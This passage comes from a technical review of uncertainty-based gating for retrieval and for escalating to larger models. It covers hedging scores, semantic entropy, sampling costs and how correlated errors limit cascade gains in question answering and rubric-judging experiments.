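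The score comes from the wording of the first answer. It falls with phrases such as "I believe" or "I cannot determine" and rises with names and numbers. It also depends on the answer's length and how many of the question's entities the answer mentions. Its ECE is 0.107, about a quarter of what Sah and colleagues found for stated confidence. But its AUROC for whether graph search would give a better answer is 0.478, slightly worse than chance. Adding the model's own rating of how well the passages supported an answer worsened the ECE to 0.207 but slightly improved the AUROC, to 0.495.

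Lathkar puts the possible gain from routing at 0.285, the difference between an F1 of 0.195 with vector search alone and the oracle's 0.480. Nearly all of that gain comes from graph search itself, since sending every question to graph search already scores 0.472, only 0.008 below the oracle. A good gate could mainly reduce the number of graph searches, because the oracle needs them for only 1,036 of the 1,800 questions.

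A router that used only features of the question, such as the number of reasoning steps and the density of names, had an AUROC of 0.537. It reached an F1 of 0.295, against 0.222 for the system with the hedging score. But after escalating, the hedging system searched the graph with a follow-up question instead of the original one, which captured only about 15% of graph search's advantage. With the same help as the router and the same escalation rate of 32%, the hedging score reached 0.291. Random escalation at that rate would be expected to reach 0.284, so neither method did much better than random. At a 72% escalation rate, the hedging score reached 0.385, slightly below the roughly 0.395 expected from random escalation.

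### Why a search may not cure ignorance

A model can be right to doubt its answer and still gain nothing from searching the same collection again, most simply because the answer isn't in it. Lathkar let a system search repeatedly in the same index of a few thousand text chunks per dataset. Its overall F1 was 0.192, against 0.195 for a single search, because later searches kept returning the same chunks. On Natural Questions, though, repeated searching raised F1 from 0.070 to 0.222.

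A search can also return text that seems relevant but lacks the information needed to answer the question. Lathkar read 200 HotpotQA cases in which vector search did worse than graph search. In about 60% of them, the passages described both ends of the chain of facts but not the link between them. In another fifth, the passages were about a different person or thing with the same name, and in the remaining fifth they lacked a specific detail such as a year. When the link was missing, the model typically rated the passages' adequacy at 0.7 to 0.9.

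Text like this may reverse the usual pattern. On MuSiQue, graph search helped on 48% of the questions in the least confident fifth and on 71% in the most confident fifth. Lathkar attributes this to the model filling in the missing link from memory and writing a fluent, specific answer, which receives a high confidence score. The reversal was strongest on questions with three steps, where higher confidence predicted the need to escalate with an AUROC of 0.702. On a fresh sample of 200 such questions, the AUROC was 0.531, which is compatible with chance, so the reversal may be much weaker than it first appeared or specific to the original sample.

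Retrieved documents can also turn right answers wrong. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, always retrieving did slightly worse than never retrieving for both Gemini and Claude on TriviaQA. The oracle's passage counts suggest that retrieval made the answer worse on roughly a fifth of questions. The oracle searched on about 80% of questions, although retrieval improved F1 on only 35%, so it evidently also searched when the answers with and without retrieval scored the same, and skipped the search only when retrieval hurt. A confidence check after the search won't necessarily catch these cases. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey with experiments, standard scores may not reflect a contradiction between the retrieved evidence and the answer.

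Finally, a model can be unsure because it has learned several answers rather than none. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) illustrates the difference with football coaches. Few documents mention the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English club, so a model may never have learned the name. It has probably learned several names for Chelsea's head coach, each correct at some time. The model's confidence score can be low for both questions.

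One proposal is to measure missing knowledge and conflicting knowledge separately. The measure of missing knowledge is how often the fact occurs in the model's training text, with fewer occurrences meaning a larger gap. The measure of conflicting knowledge is the entropy of the counts for the competing versions of the fact. If the text names four different coaches for a team, in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the mentions, the entropy is 1.85 bits. A fact that occurs only three times, always in the same version, has an entropy of zero. Small probes would estimate both quantities from the model's activations in one pass. The system would then retrieve when knowledge is missing, and let the model reason longer or compare several answers when knowledge conflicts.

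The second remedy is questionable for their own example. Reasoning can pick the most recent coach the model knows of, but only a search can reveal that the club has since appointed another. The proposal is also mostly untested. In preliminary results on Natural Questions with an older model, Llama-2-7b-chat, gates that use a single entropy score beat always retrieving by 2.1 and 3.3 points. These results support using uncertainty as a trigger, but they don't show that separating its causes helps.

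An ambiguous question is a different problem, because the missing information is what the user meant. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sorts uncertain questions by cause and then clarifies them. Clarification cut Llama3-8B's uncertainty on the ambiguous questions by 37%, more than on questions where the model lacked knowledge. The experiment did not measure accuracy, but a system that asked users what they meant would probably do better on ambiguous questions than one that searched.

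### Where low confidence is a fair stand-in

None of this matters if retrieval repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones at about the same rates, $r$ and $s$, on every kind of question. The benefit is then

$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s = r - p\,(r+s),$$

which falls steadily as $p$, the probability of a right unaided answer, rises. Ranking questions by low confidence is then the same as ranking them by benefit. With GPT-3's figures on PopQA ($r$ = 0.26, $s$ = 0.29), a search is worth 0.20 of a right answer at $p$ = 0.1 and costs 0.24 at $p$ = 0.9. An operator whose documents cover all the users' questions about equally well is close to this case.

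*Retrieval as a Decision* divided questions by whether the uncertainty score was high or low and whether retrieval helped or hurt. When the score was the gap between the two most likely tokens, confident errors that retrieval would have fixed were rare. When retrieval changed the result, the model had usually been uncertain. But retrieval helped on some of these questions and hurt on others, so the score was better at predicting whether retrieval would change the result than whether it would help.

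Stated confidence from a commercial model can do worse. Gemini's gate skipped the search on more than half of Natural Questions and scored 0.368, while always retrieving scored 0.415. This was the gate's only significant loss to a fixed policy in Sah and colleagues' tests. It suggests Gemini was confident on many questions where retrieved passages would have improved its answer.

### Training a gate on the benefit itself

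The alternative is to predict $q - p$, the quantity the decision rule uses. This requires the same model to answer each training question both with and without the help. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) trains predictors on this gain. One that uses the model's internal state narrows a previously very large gap between predicting the gain before the model writes its answer and predicting it afterwards.

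Lathkar's data show how much the training target matters. A model that combined many small decision trees was trained to predict which search would give the better answer. It used only two inputs, the hedging score and a second score based on the self-rating and agreement among sampled answers, and had an AUROC of 0.678. A logistic regression on the same inputs reached only 0.524, since it can't learn that a high score sometimes calls for escalation and sometimes doesn't. Adding question features to the trees raised the AUROC to 0.693. At a 32% escalation rate, the router with these added features scored 0.324, compared with 0.300 for a similar router that used only the question.

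Collecting paired data takes a lot of resources, and each pair carries little information. On PopQA, retrieval changed the result on 27% of questions, helping on some and hurting on others. Estimating the average benefit for one kind of question to within five points, with 95% confidence, would take about 400 pairs. Lathkar's router had an AUROC of 0.506 when trained on 100 questions, 0.607 on 200 and 0.673 on all 1,800. A router trained on the advertised 200 questions is therefore noticeably weaker than the one behind the F1 results, which used cross-validation over the whole set.

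A predictor's usefulness also depends on when it runs. If it runs after the search, it can keep bad passages from overturning a good draft, but it can't save the system a search. A predictor that sees only the question and the draft can prevent unnecessary searches, though it has to guess what each search would return. The labels in both cases apply to one combination of model, search engine and document collection, so an operator who replaces any of the three needs new pairs. New pairs are also needed if the operator uses a larger model instead of a search.

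## Disagreement among sampled answers as a reason to call a larger model

Calling a larger model requires no document collection, but it helps only if the larger model succeeds where the smaller one fails. Pishehvar and colleagues tested whether disagreement among a small model's sampled answers can predict when this happens. The method worked well on school mathematics, but not on artificial arithmetic or questions about obscure facts.

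### From ten answers to one number

Semantic entropy turns the disagreement into a number. Suppose a small model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times with some randomness. Six answers name Canberra in different words, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. An entailment model, a separate network that estimates whether one statement implies another, compares the answers in pairs. Two answers join the same group only if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. Given the question, "It's Canberra" and "Canberra is Australia's capital" imply each other, so they belong together. The three groups hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the answers, and their entropy is

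$$H = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) = 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

Ten answers can produce at most $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits of entropy, and dividing by this maximum gives a score of 0.39. The score ranges from 0, when all ten answers have the same meaning, to 1, when all ten have different meanings. The gate escalates if the score is above a threshold and otherwise returns an answer from the largest group.

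Mutual implication is a strict test. When Pishehvar and colleagues ran the same question, several samples correctly named Canberra but added invented details about its region and history. A short answer doesn't imply the extra claims in a long one, so the answers ended up in separate groups, with a normalised entropy of 1, even though nearly all of them agreed. The researchers then cut each response down to its final answer before comparing. On a mathematics problem, the method then does little more than count matching numbers, and they acknowledge that their version is close to plain self-consistency.

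In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) weighted each group of same-meaning answers by the model's token probabilities, but found that simple counts work about as well. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for P(True). They also note that semantic entropy misses errors the model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero.

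### Three things the score might predict

Pishehvar and colleagues define three targets. *Small-model error* means the small model is wrong. *Useful escalation* means the small model is wrong and the large one is right. *Large-model success* means the large model is right, whether or not the small one is. The same score can have very different AUROCs for the three targets.

As noted in the worked example, escalation helps most on questions of medium difficulty. These invented probabilities illustrate the size of that peak benefit, assuming that the two models succeed or fail independently on questions of the same difficulty.

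| Difficulty | Small model right | Large model right | Small-model error | Useful escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Middling | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Hard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Small-model error rises with each row of the table, while useful escalation rises and then falls. The small model's answers can vary as much on a hard question as on a moderately hard one, and they don't directly show how the large model would do. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore consider useful escalation an unfair target for a score computed from the small model alone, and mainly judge semantic entropy by small-model error. That is reasonable for measuring self-knowledge, but operators pay for large-model calls to get useful escalations.

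### School mathematics against a difficulty baseline

The main experiment sampled ten answers to each of 250 GSM8K problems from Google's open model Gemma 3 1B and used the larger Gemma 3 12B for escalation. A score can look good just because it tracks problem difficulty. To rule this out, the researchers also scored each problem by difficulty alone, measured by the number of calculation lines in the reference solution.

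They ran this difficulty baseline in two versions. The raw version ranks problems by difficulty and assumes that harder problems are more likely to meet the target. The calibrated version takes other problems of about the same difficulty, usually eight, and uses the share of them that meet the target. It can therefore handle cases where problems of medium difficulty are the most likely to meet the target, but its estimates are noisy because they come from so few problems. The researchers recommend requiring a score to beat whichever version does better.

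| AUROC on GSM8K | Small-model error | Useful escalation | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| Token probability | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.490 |
| Difficulty, raw | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.633 |
| Difficulty, calibrated | 0.558 | 0.499 | 0.535 |

Semantic entropy beats the better baseline by 0.222 at predicting small-model error, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. On 150 other GSM8K problems it reached 0.863, against 0.621 for raw difficulty, measured by the number of lines in the solution. That baseline had an advantage, because counting the lines requires having the solution. So semantic entropy evidently distinguishes between problems that take the same number of steps.

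The 0.734 for useful escalation is much lower, but by the formula used for retrieval above, even a score that perfectly separated the small model's right answers from its wrong ones would have an AUROC of only 0.73. The small model got 37.2% of the problems right, the large model fixed another 20%, and both got the remaining 42.8% wrong, so escalating wouldn't have helped with most of the small model's errors. Semantic entropy matches that 0.73 even though it detects errors imperfectly, which suggests that it also ranks the errors the large model can fix slightly above the rest. That may be noise, since the AUROC was 0.682 with a fresh set of samples for the same 250 problems and 0.648 on the 150 other problems.

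Semantic entropy predicts the large model's errors no better than raw difficulty does. Disagreement among a small model's answers seems to predict those errors because the same problems are difficult for both models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* supports this explanation. On two sets of competition mathematics, the rank correlation between one model's semantic entropy and the share of other models that failed the problem was about 0.51. It was still 0.44 among problems that the first model answered correctly.

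The same study found that the length of a solution tracked difficulty about as well, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.57. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that simple measures of answer length can rival semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers to factual questions. Answer length can be measured without extra samples, so it would have been a useful second baseline on GSM8K, and more practical than the number of lines in a solution.

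As a gate, semantic entropy did well. The small model alone gets 37.2% right, the large model alone 48.4% and the oracle gate 57.2%.

| Escalated (%) | Accuracy with semantic entropy (%) | Accuracy with random escalation (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 42.4 | 39.1 | 3.3 |
| 37 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 8.7 |
| 56 | 52.8 | 43.5 | 9.3 |
| 77 | 51.6 | 46.0 | 5.6 |
| 89 | 49.6 | 47.3 | 2.3 |

At a 56% escalation rate, the gate sent about 140 problems to the large model, which corrected roughly 45 of the 50 errors it could fix and changed six right answers to wrong ones. The gate also beat the large model used alone by 4.4 points. Only one of the two was right on about 21 problems, the gate on 16 and the large model on five. This would be fairly good evidence for the gate if the researchers had fixed the threshold in advance, but they chose it from the curve for the same 250 problems, so the lead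 is probably somewhat too large.

The large model's accuracy of 48.4% is also low for school mathematics. The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens, and a solution cut off before its final number would usually count as wrong. If the limit made the large model fail many problems it could otherwise have solved, its true accuracy is higher and there is less reason to keep any of the small model's answers.

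### Arithmetic that gives away its own difficulty

Before GSM8K, the researchers used artificial arithmetic problems whose difficulty they set by multiplying the number of digits per number by the number of operations. For example, "347 + 862 − 519" has three-digit numbers and two operations, so its difficulty is 6. On 96 such problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.830 in one run and 0.867 in another. This was about as good as on GSM8K, and the researchers at first accepted it as a success.

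They then added the difficulty baseline, which scored 0.839 and 0.830. A simple text-matching rule can determine this difficulty from the question without calling any model, so sampling ten answers and comparing them gave no benefit. The rule was better at predicting large-model failure, scoring 0.791 against 0.722 and 0.714.

The two runs used the same problems and models and differed only in their random samples, but their AUROCs differed by 0.037. Pishehvar and colleagues therefore treat differences below about 0.04 as noise. Results from fewer problems are less reliable. A 15-problem pilot gave an AUROC of 0.929 for small-model error. In the same pilot, a combination of semantic entropy and token probability scored 0.602 to 0.630 for useful escalation, but on 100 problems every score fell to between 0.50 and 0.53.

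How well token probability worked also depended on the benchmark. On the arithmetic task it was below chance in all four measurements (0.38 to 0.43), so adding it to semantic entropy made the combined score worse. On GSM8K it was above chance, and adding it raised the AUROC for useful escalation from 0.734 to 0.749.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) controls for difficulty in another way, by computing AUROC only over pairs of attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Its confidence estimate beat the model's stated confidence by 0.08 AUROC over all pairs and by 0.05 over the matched pairs, so difficulty explained part of the lead. This control needs enough questions at each difficulty level, but it removes the effect of difficulty without a separate baseline.

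### Checking the headroom before the experiment

The arithmetic test had a second limitation that no score could have overcome. The large model got 65.6% right and the oracle gate 67.7%, a difference of 2.1 points, or two problems out of 96. The oracle can beat the large model only where the small model is right and the large one is wrong, which happened on 8.8% of the problems in GSM8K.

An operator can estimate this headroom before computing any score by running both models on a sample of questions and counting those that only the larger model answers correctly. About 100 questions are usually enough to distinguish a headroom of 2 percentage points from one of 9. A sample that size can't establish that there is no headroom, because finding no such question in 100 is still compatible with a true share of up to 3%.

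PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, failed the check. In a trial run, Gemma 3 12B got 28% right and the 1B model 12%, and the 1B model got nothing right that the 12B model missed. (A grading error had earlier put these scores at 12% and 4%, because the software kept only the last sentence of each response, which often left out the answer.) Neither model had the facts needed for the remaining 72%. Pishehvar and colleagues conclude that these questions need retrieval rather than escalation. They didn't test semantic entropy on them.

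However, the headroom check measures only accuracy, not cost. On PopQA, an oracle gate would match the large model's accuracy while calling it on 16% of the questions, so a good gate could still save a lot of money. Semantic entropy probably would not have achieved those savings. With these shares, even a perfect detector of small-model errors has an AUROC of only 0.57 for useful escalation, because it doesn't distinguish the 16% of questions that the large model would correct from the 72% that both models get wrong.

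Headroom is also easy to overestimate when models answer with some randomness, because the usual oracle counts lucky answers as successes, as in the retrieval experiments. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives a stricter limit for a router that chooses a model before any answer is generated. On each question, such a router's chance of success is at most that of the model more likely to answer correctly. The limit doesn't apply to a cascade, which has the small model's answers before it decides, but a gate can use a lucky answer only if it can recognise one. In the GSM8K experiment, drawing new samples for the same problems changed the headroom from 8.8 to 11.2 points.

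Choosing among models can gain much less when the models are stronger. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), Chen drew 30 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from three models. Nemotron Nano, NVIDIA's 9-billion-parameter reasoning model, got 96.1% right. Always choosing the best of the three models for each problem would raise this to an estimated 97.4%, a gain of 1.3 points. An oracle based on a single answer per model scored between 97.4% and 98.6%, depending on which answer it used, so the choice of sample alone could nearly double the apparent gain.

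### What ten samples cost

A semantic-entropy gate pays for all its samples on every question, including those it doesn't escalate. Let one small-model answer cost 1 and one large-model answer cost $\gamma$. With $k$ samples per question and a share $r$ of questions escalated, the gate costs $k + r\gamma$ per question, while always calling the large model costs $\gamma$. The gate is cheaper when

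$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}.$$

With one sample, the gate is the ordinary cascade from the start of the report. With ten samples and 56% of questions escalated, the large model must cost at least 23 times as much as the small one for the gate to save money. Pishehvar and colleagues price Gemma 3 12B at 12 times the 1B model, based on the approximate ratio of their parameter counts. At that price, the gate costs $10 + 0.56 \times 12 = 16.7$ units per question, 39% more than the 12 units for the large model alone.

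Escalating fewer questions doesn't help much. If a call to the large model costs 12 times as much as one sample from the small model, drawing ten samples per question is cheaper than always calling the large model only when the gate escalates fewer than one question in six. At about that rate, the gate's accuracy on GSM8K was 42.4%, six points below the large model's at the same cost.

The researchers first missed this because they counted the whole set of samples as one unit, whatever its size. They then repeated the experiment with three, five and ten samples. The AUROC for small-model error was 0.791 with three, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten, so going from five to ten brought no measurable improvement. The table shows some of the better settings, where "combined" means semantic entropy together with token probability.

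| Samples | Score | Escalated (%) | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (large model only) | – | 100 | 48.4 | 12.0 |
| 3 | Combined | 70 | 50.0 | 11.4 |
| 5 | Combined | 40 | 50.8 | 9.8 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 55 | 52.0 | 11.6 |
| 10 | Semantic entropy | 55 | 51.2 | 16.6 |

Drawing five samples can therefore save 3% to 18% in these settings. The accuracy gains are less certain, because the difference between 50.8% and 48.4% is six problems, and the researchers again chose the thresholds using the same problems on which they report results. Sampling also improves the small model's own accuracy, because the gate returns the most common answer. That accuracy was 31.2% with three samples, 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten.

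*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian method that detects wrong answers equally well with 41% fewer samples on average. That would cut ten samples to about six. If the larger model costs 12 times as much per answer, sampling six times would then be cheaper than always calling the larger model, as long as the gate escalates fewer than half of the questions.

The overhead of sampling matters much less when the size gap between the models is larger. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) asked several different small models once each and escalated to Llama 3.1 70B when their answers disagreed. Using 40% of the large model's compute, the cascade scored 84.3% on SQuAD, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. On TriviaQA it scored 75.0%, below both the large model (80.7%) and a cascade that used one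 small model's token probabilities (77.6%). The three small models used for TriviaQA have about 18 billion parameters in total, a quarter of the large model's, so sampling them took relatively little compute, but disagreement was a weaker signal than token probability on short factual answers.

Parameter count is a rough proxy for price. Ten samples of the same question can share the processing of the prompt, so they may cost less than ten separate calls. But the formula leaves out the cost of the entailment model, which has to compare up to 45 pairs of answers in both directions.

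Answer length can determine whether sampling a small model several times costs less than calling a larger one. In Chen's experiment, the median answer was 463 tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and 1,890 for Nemotron Nano. Based on parameters alone, a Llama answer should cost almost eight times as much as a Nano answer. Multiplying parameters by median length reduces the ratio to about two, so three Nano samples would cost more than one Llama answer. An operator would need to measure prices on the actual system before relying on this estimate.

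### Reusing old outcomes instead of sampling

Pishehvar and colleagues also tried to avoid live sampling by running both models once on a set of questions and storing the results. For a new question, the system finds the stored questions with the most similar text and takes a weighted vote over how the models did on them. This needs one cheap text comparison and no small-model samples before the decision, so at a 56% escalation rate the gate costs 6.8 units per question instead of 16.7. Storing 150 questions costs 3,300 units, which the operator recovers after about 635 new questions if the alternative is always calling the large model.

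On 60 arithmetic problems, the vote predicted large-model success with an AUROC of 0.908. On 100 GSM8K problems, the AUROC was 0.518, close to chance. The researchers say they predicted this drop before running GSM8K. They had checked how well the stored neighbours of an arithmetic problem predicted its difficulty, and found a rank correlation of 0.98. Similar-looking arithmetic problems were equally hard, so the lookup was mostly measuring difficulty. On GSM8K, where a problem's wording is a poor guide to how many steps the solution takes, the correlation was 0.23.

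The lookup predicted small-model errors on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.872 for live sampling. Pishehvar and colleagues call this a weaker but real signal, which overstates the evidence. They give no confidence interval because they kept no scores for individual questions, but with 100 questions the standard error is about 0.06, so 0.607 is less than two standard errors above chance. At its default threshold, the lookup made the correct escalation decision on 73% of the problems. Never escalating would have been correct on 80%, because escalation was useful for only a fifth of them.

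The weak result on GSM8K fits a wider pattern. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 routing methods that see only the question and found that many reach about the same accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data and larger encoders helped only a little. The paper suggests adding information from a first attempt, such as a confidence estimate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* similarly uses the model's attempt to estimate confidence from stored outcomes. It looks up earlier attempts using the task and the model's written reflection on its attempt, which includes its stated confidence.

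Probing the small model's activations is another way to use its own processing without drawing many samples, although Pishehvar and colleagues still combined their probe with semantic entropy. They trained it to predict useful escalation on 72 arithmetic problems with Gemma 3 270M and 4B. On 26 test problems, the AUROC for useful escalation rose from 0.733 with semantic entropy alone to 0.895 in the best version. Accuracy at a 30% escalation rate rose from 57.7% to 61.5%, or one more right answer. An earlier version with an AUROC of 0.848 had left accuracy unchanged. The test is too small to show whether the better AUROC leads to better decisions, and the researchers appear to have chosen between versions by their results on these same 26 problems.

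## When the larger model repeats the smaller model's errors

Most cascades send low-confidence predictions to a second model and assume it will do better on them. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by using one model's confidence to pick out its doubtful predictions and giving them to several second models. The study then counted how many errors each second model corrected and how many right answers it changed to wrong ones.

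The task is to decide whether a news article is negative, neutral or positive towards a named person or organisation. The first model is an encoder, a fairly small network that reads text and outputs a probability for each label. The second opinion comes from another encoder or from Gemma 3 27B, a much larger language model that also sees the first encoder's label and probabilities. Despite its size, Gemma is a worse classifier than the first encoder on all four test sets when it doesn't have that information. To get a confidence score, the researchers trained three copies of the first encoder and ran each copy ten times per article, with random parts of the network switched off. They then averaged each label's probability over the 30 runs and used the highest average as the score.

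### Three tests of one score

Chatterjee and colleagues separate three questions about a confidence score. The first is whether it is calibrated, so that predictions with a confidence of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 3.0 to 9.8 percentage points across the datasets and their language subsets, excluding one subset of 15 records. The second is whether the score ranks errors ahead of correct predictions, and its AUROC on this ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. The third is whether a second model improves the selected predictions. The change in accuracy is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct predictions it makes wrong, divided by the total number of records.

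The score does reasonably well on the first two tests. Errors were 2.1 to 4.4 times as common in the least confident 10% of predictions as overall. The table shows how two of the second opinions handled that 10%. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points over the whole test set.

| Test set | Selected | Wrong | Encoder average: corrected / spoiled | Accuracy change | Gemma: corrected / spoiled | Accuracy change |
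|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AspectBench, Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian | 1,241 | 524 | 198 / 110 | +0.71 | 98 / 67 | +0.25 |
| AspectBench, Slovenian | 774 | 260 | 60 / 36 | +0.31 | 22 / 11 | +0.14 |
| SentiCoref, Slovenian | 216 | 90 | 20 / 42 | −1.02 | 11 / 9 | +0.09 |
| NewsMTSC, English | 115 | 52 | 25 / 12 | +1.13 | 16 / 5 | +0.96 |

The selection worked about equally well on both datasets, with 42% of the selected predictions wrong on SentiCoref and 45% on NewsMTSC. But averaging the two encoders' probabilities lowered accuracy on SentiCoref and raised it on NewsMTSC. Correcting all 90 selected errors on SentiCoref would have added 4.2 points of accuracy, while Gemma got only two more of the 2,155 answers right, a gain of about 0.1 points.

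The researchers' main measure is Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight however rare they are, so an escalation can raise Macro-F1 while lowering accuracy. When the prompt hid the name of the person or organisation, Gemma corrected eight SentiCoref predictions but made 17 correct ones wrong, and accuracy fell by 0.42 points. Macro-F1 rose by 0.1 points because all eight corrections were on negative or positive articles, while 16 of the 17 new errors were on neutral ones, which are far more common. An operator looking for hostile coverage might accept the lower accuracy in exchange for those corrections.

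Sending more predictions to Gemma didn't help either. On average over 18 combinations of dataset and prompt, Gemma corrected about six more answers than it spoiled among the least confident 10% of predictions. Among the next 10%, it spoiled about two more than it corrected. The score was still finding errors, because the error rate among the predictions left with the first encoder kept falling as more were sent to Gemma.

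An operator has to choose a policy without seeing the test results, so the researchers compared 80 policies on development documents. The policies combined four uncertainty scores, four shares of escalated predictions and five ways of using the second model. The policy that did best on those documents raised Macro-F1 on the test set by 1.0 points on SentiCoref (95% interval −0.5 to 2.8) and by 1.7 on NewsMTSC (0.5 to 3.0). The policies that turned out best on the test set would have raised it by 4.2 and 2.3 points. Choosing well is hard partly because results on development data can be misleading. On SentiCoref, the policies' test-set ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the larger part of the development data, but −0.81 with their ranking on the smaller part.

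### How overlap limits the gain

Suppose a small model gets 80 of 100 questions right and a larger one gets 85. These totals don't determine how often both models fail on the same question. The table gives the outcomes if their errors are independent and if they mostly coincide.

| | Independent: larger right | Independent: larger wrong | Correlated: larger right | Correlated: larger wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
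| Smaller right | 68 | 12 | 78 | 2 |
| Smaller wrong | 17 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

With a self-knowledge score whose AUROC is 1, the cascade escalates exactly the 20 questions the small model gets wrong. If the two models' errors are independent, the larger model corrects 17 of the 20 and the cascade answers 97 questions correctly. If their errors are correlated, the larger model corrects seven and the cascade answers 87 correctly, only two more than the larger model alone. No score can do better in the correlated case, because both models get the other 13 wrong.

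Escalating 20 questions at random gives 81 right answers on average, whether the errors are independent or correlated. Replacing a useless score with a perfect one therefore adds 16 right answers when the errors are independent and six when they are correlated. Smaller improvements in AUROC lose value in a similar way. The correlated cascade still saves calls to the larger model, reaching 87 right answers with 20 calls instead of 100.

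### What the repeated-error percentages count

A model with a different design might make different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this by comparing two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models from their vendors' fast, lower-priced tiers: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five models judged the same 5,003 cases from nine datasets with human ratings. Each case paired a text with one criterion from a marking rubric. Seven of the datasets mostly use ordered levels, such as 1 to 5 for grammar.

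Jev's confidence ranks its errors moderately well on six of those seven, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70. On the seventh, ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, the AUROC is 0.49, no better than chance. The AUROC for the Decider's confidence is 0.60 to 0.78 on the same six and 0.52 on ELLIPSE.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors. They took the 12 most confident errors from each of the seven datasets, 84 in all, and looked at the three language models' verdicts on them. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 gave the same wrong answer as Jev. Verdicts that were wrong in some other way didn't count as repeats. The 96% is therefore neither the share of all errors that the models have in common nor the chance that a confident verdict is wrong. Across all of Jev's errors, the share was between 58% and 68%, depending on the dataset.

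Judges that all mark strictly will often agree on a wrong answer, even if nothing in the text misled them. The researchers therefore calculated a baseline for this agreement. If Jev gives an essay level 1 for grammar and the human raters gave it level 2, the baseline for Luna is how often Luna gives level 1 to other essays that the raters placed at level 2. For the 84 confident errors, the observed agreement was 96.0%, compared with a baseline of 50.3%. For the Decider's confident errors, it was 86.5%, compared with a baseline of 47.9%.

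The language models repeat Jev's errors most often when Jev is most confident. Among Jev's errors with a confidence of 0.75 or more, 80.5% to 92.8% of the language models' verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 33.6% to 63.7%. For errors with a confidence between 0.25 and 0.5, the observed share was 32% to 56%. A cascade keeps Jev's confident verdicts, including these errors, but escalating them would have corrected few of them. On LFQA, a set of answers to everyday questions, Jev was wrong in 23 of its 171 verdicts with a confidence of 0.75 or more. The three language models repeated Jev's error in 64 of their 69 verdicts on those 23 cases.

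Rao and Callison-Burch also give an identity that shows where a cascade's advantage over its second model, the fallback, has to come from. The escalated cases get the fallback's answer either way, so

$$A_{\text{cascade}} - A_{\text{fallback}} = k\,\bigl(A_{\text{first}}^{\text{kept}} - A_{\text{fallback}}^{\text{kept}}\bigr),$$

where $k$ is the share of cases the first model keeps and the two terms in brackets are the accuracies of the two models on those cases. If both are right and wrong together on the kept cases, the bracket is close to zero, however good the AUROC. In the best Jev-first cascade for each ordered-level dataset, there were at most 14 kept cases that Jev got right and the fallback got wrong.

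The gains were correspondingly small. With thresholds chosen on one half of each dataset and tested on the other, no Jev-first cascade beat the best single judge by more than 1.5 points, and on six of the nine datasets the cascades did worse than that judge. Using higher-tier models from the same three vendors as fallbacks made little difference. These models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors, and even with thresholds picked in hindsight, no cascade using them beat the best single judge of either tier by more than 1.7 points.

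Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels. On the datasets with several raters per case, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) paired Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, and had a person who saw neither the labels nor the verdicts re-examine the disputed cases. In HaluEval, a set of answers to check against supplied evidence, the person re-examined 26 cases where both models had been marked wrong, and in 24 of them the evidence didn't support the label. But bad labels can't explain all the shared errors. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident errors that Rao and Callison-Burch sampled, and the language models still repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts.

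### Five kinds of hallucination

Because the overlap between models' errors varies with the kind of error, the same cascade can help on one task and fail on another. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of hallucination. Their cascades start with the most accurate model for each kind and send its least confident verdicts to a weaker one, which may send some of them to a third. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated texts a judge flags and the share of clean texts it accepts.

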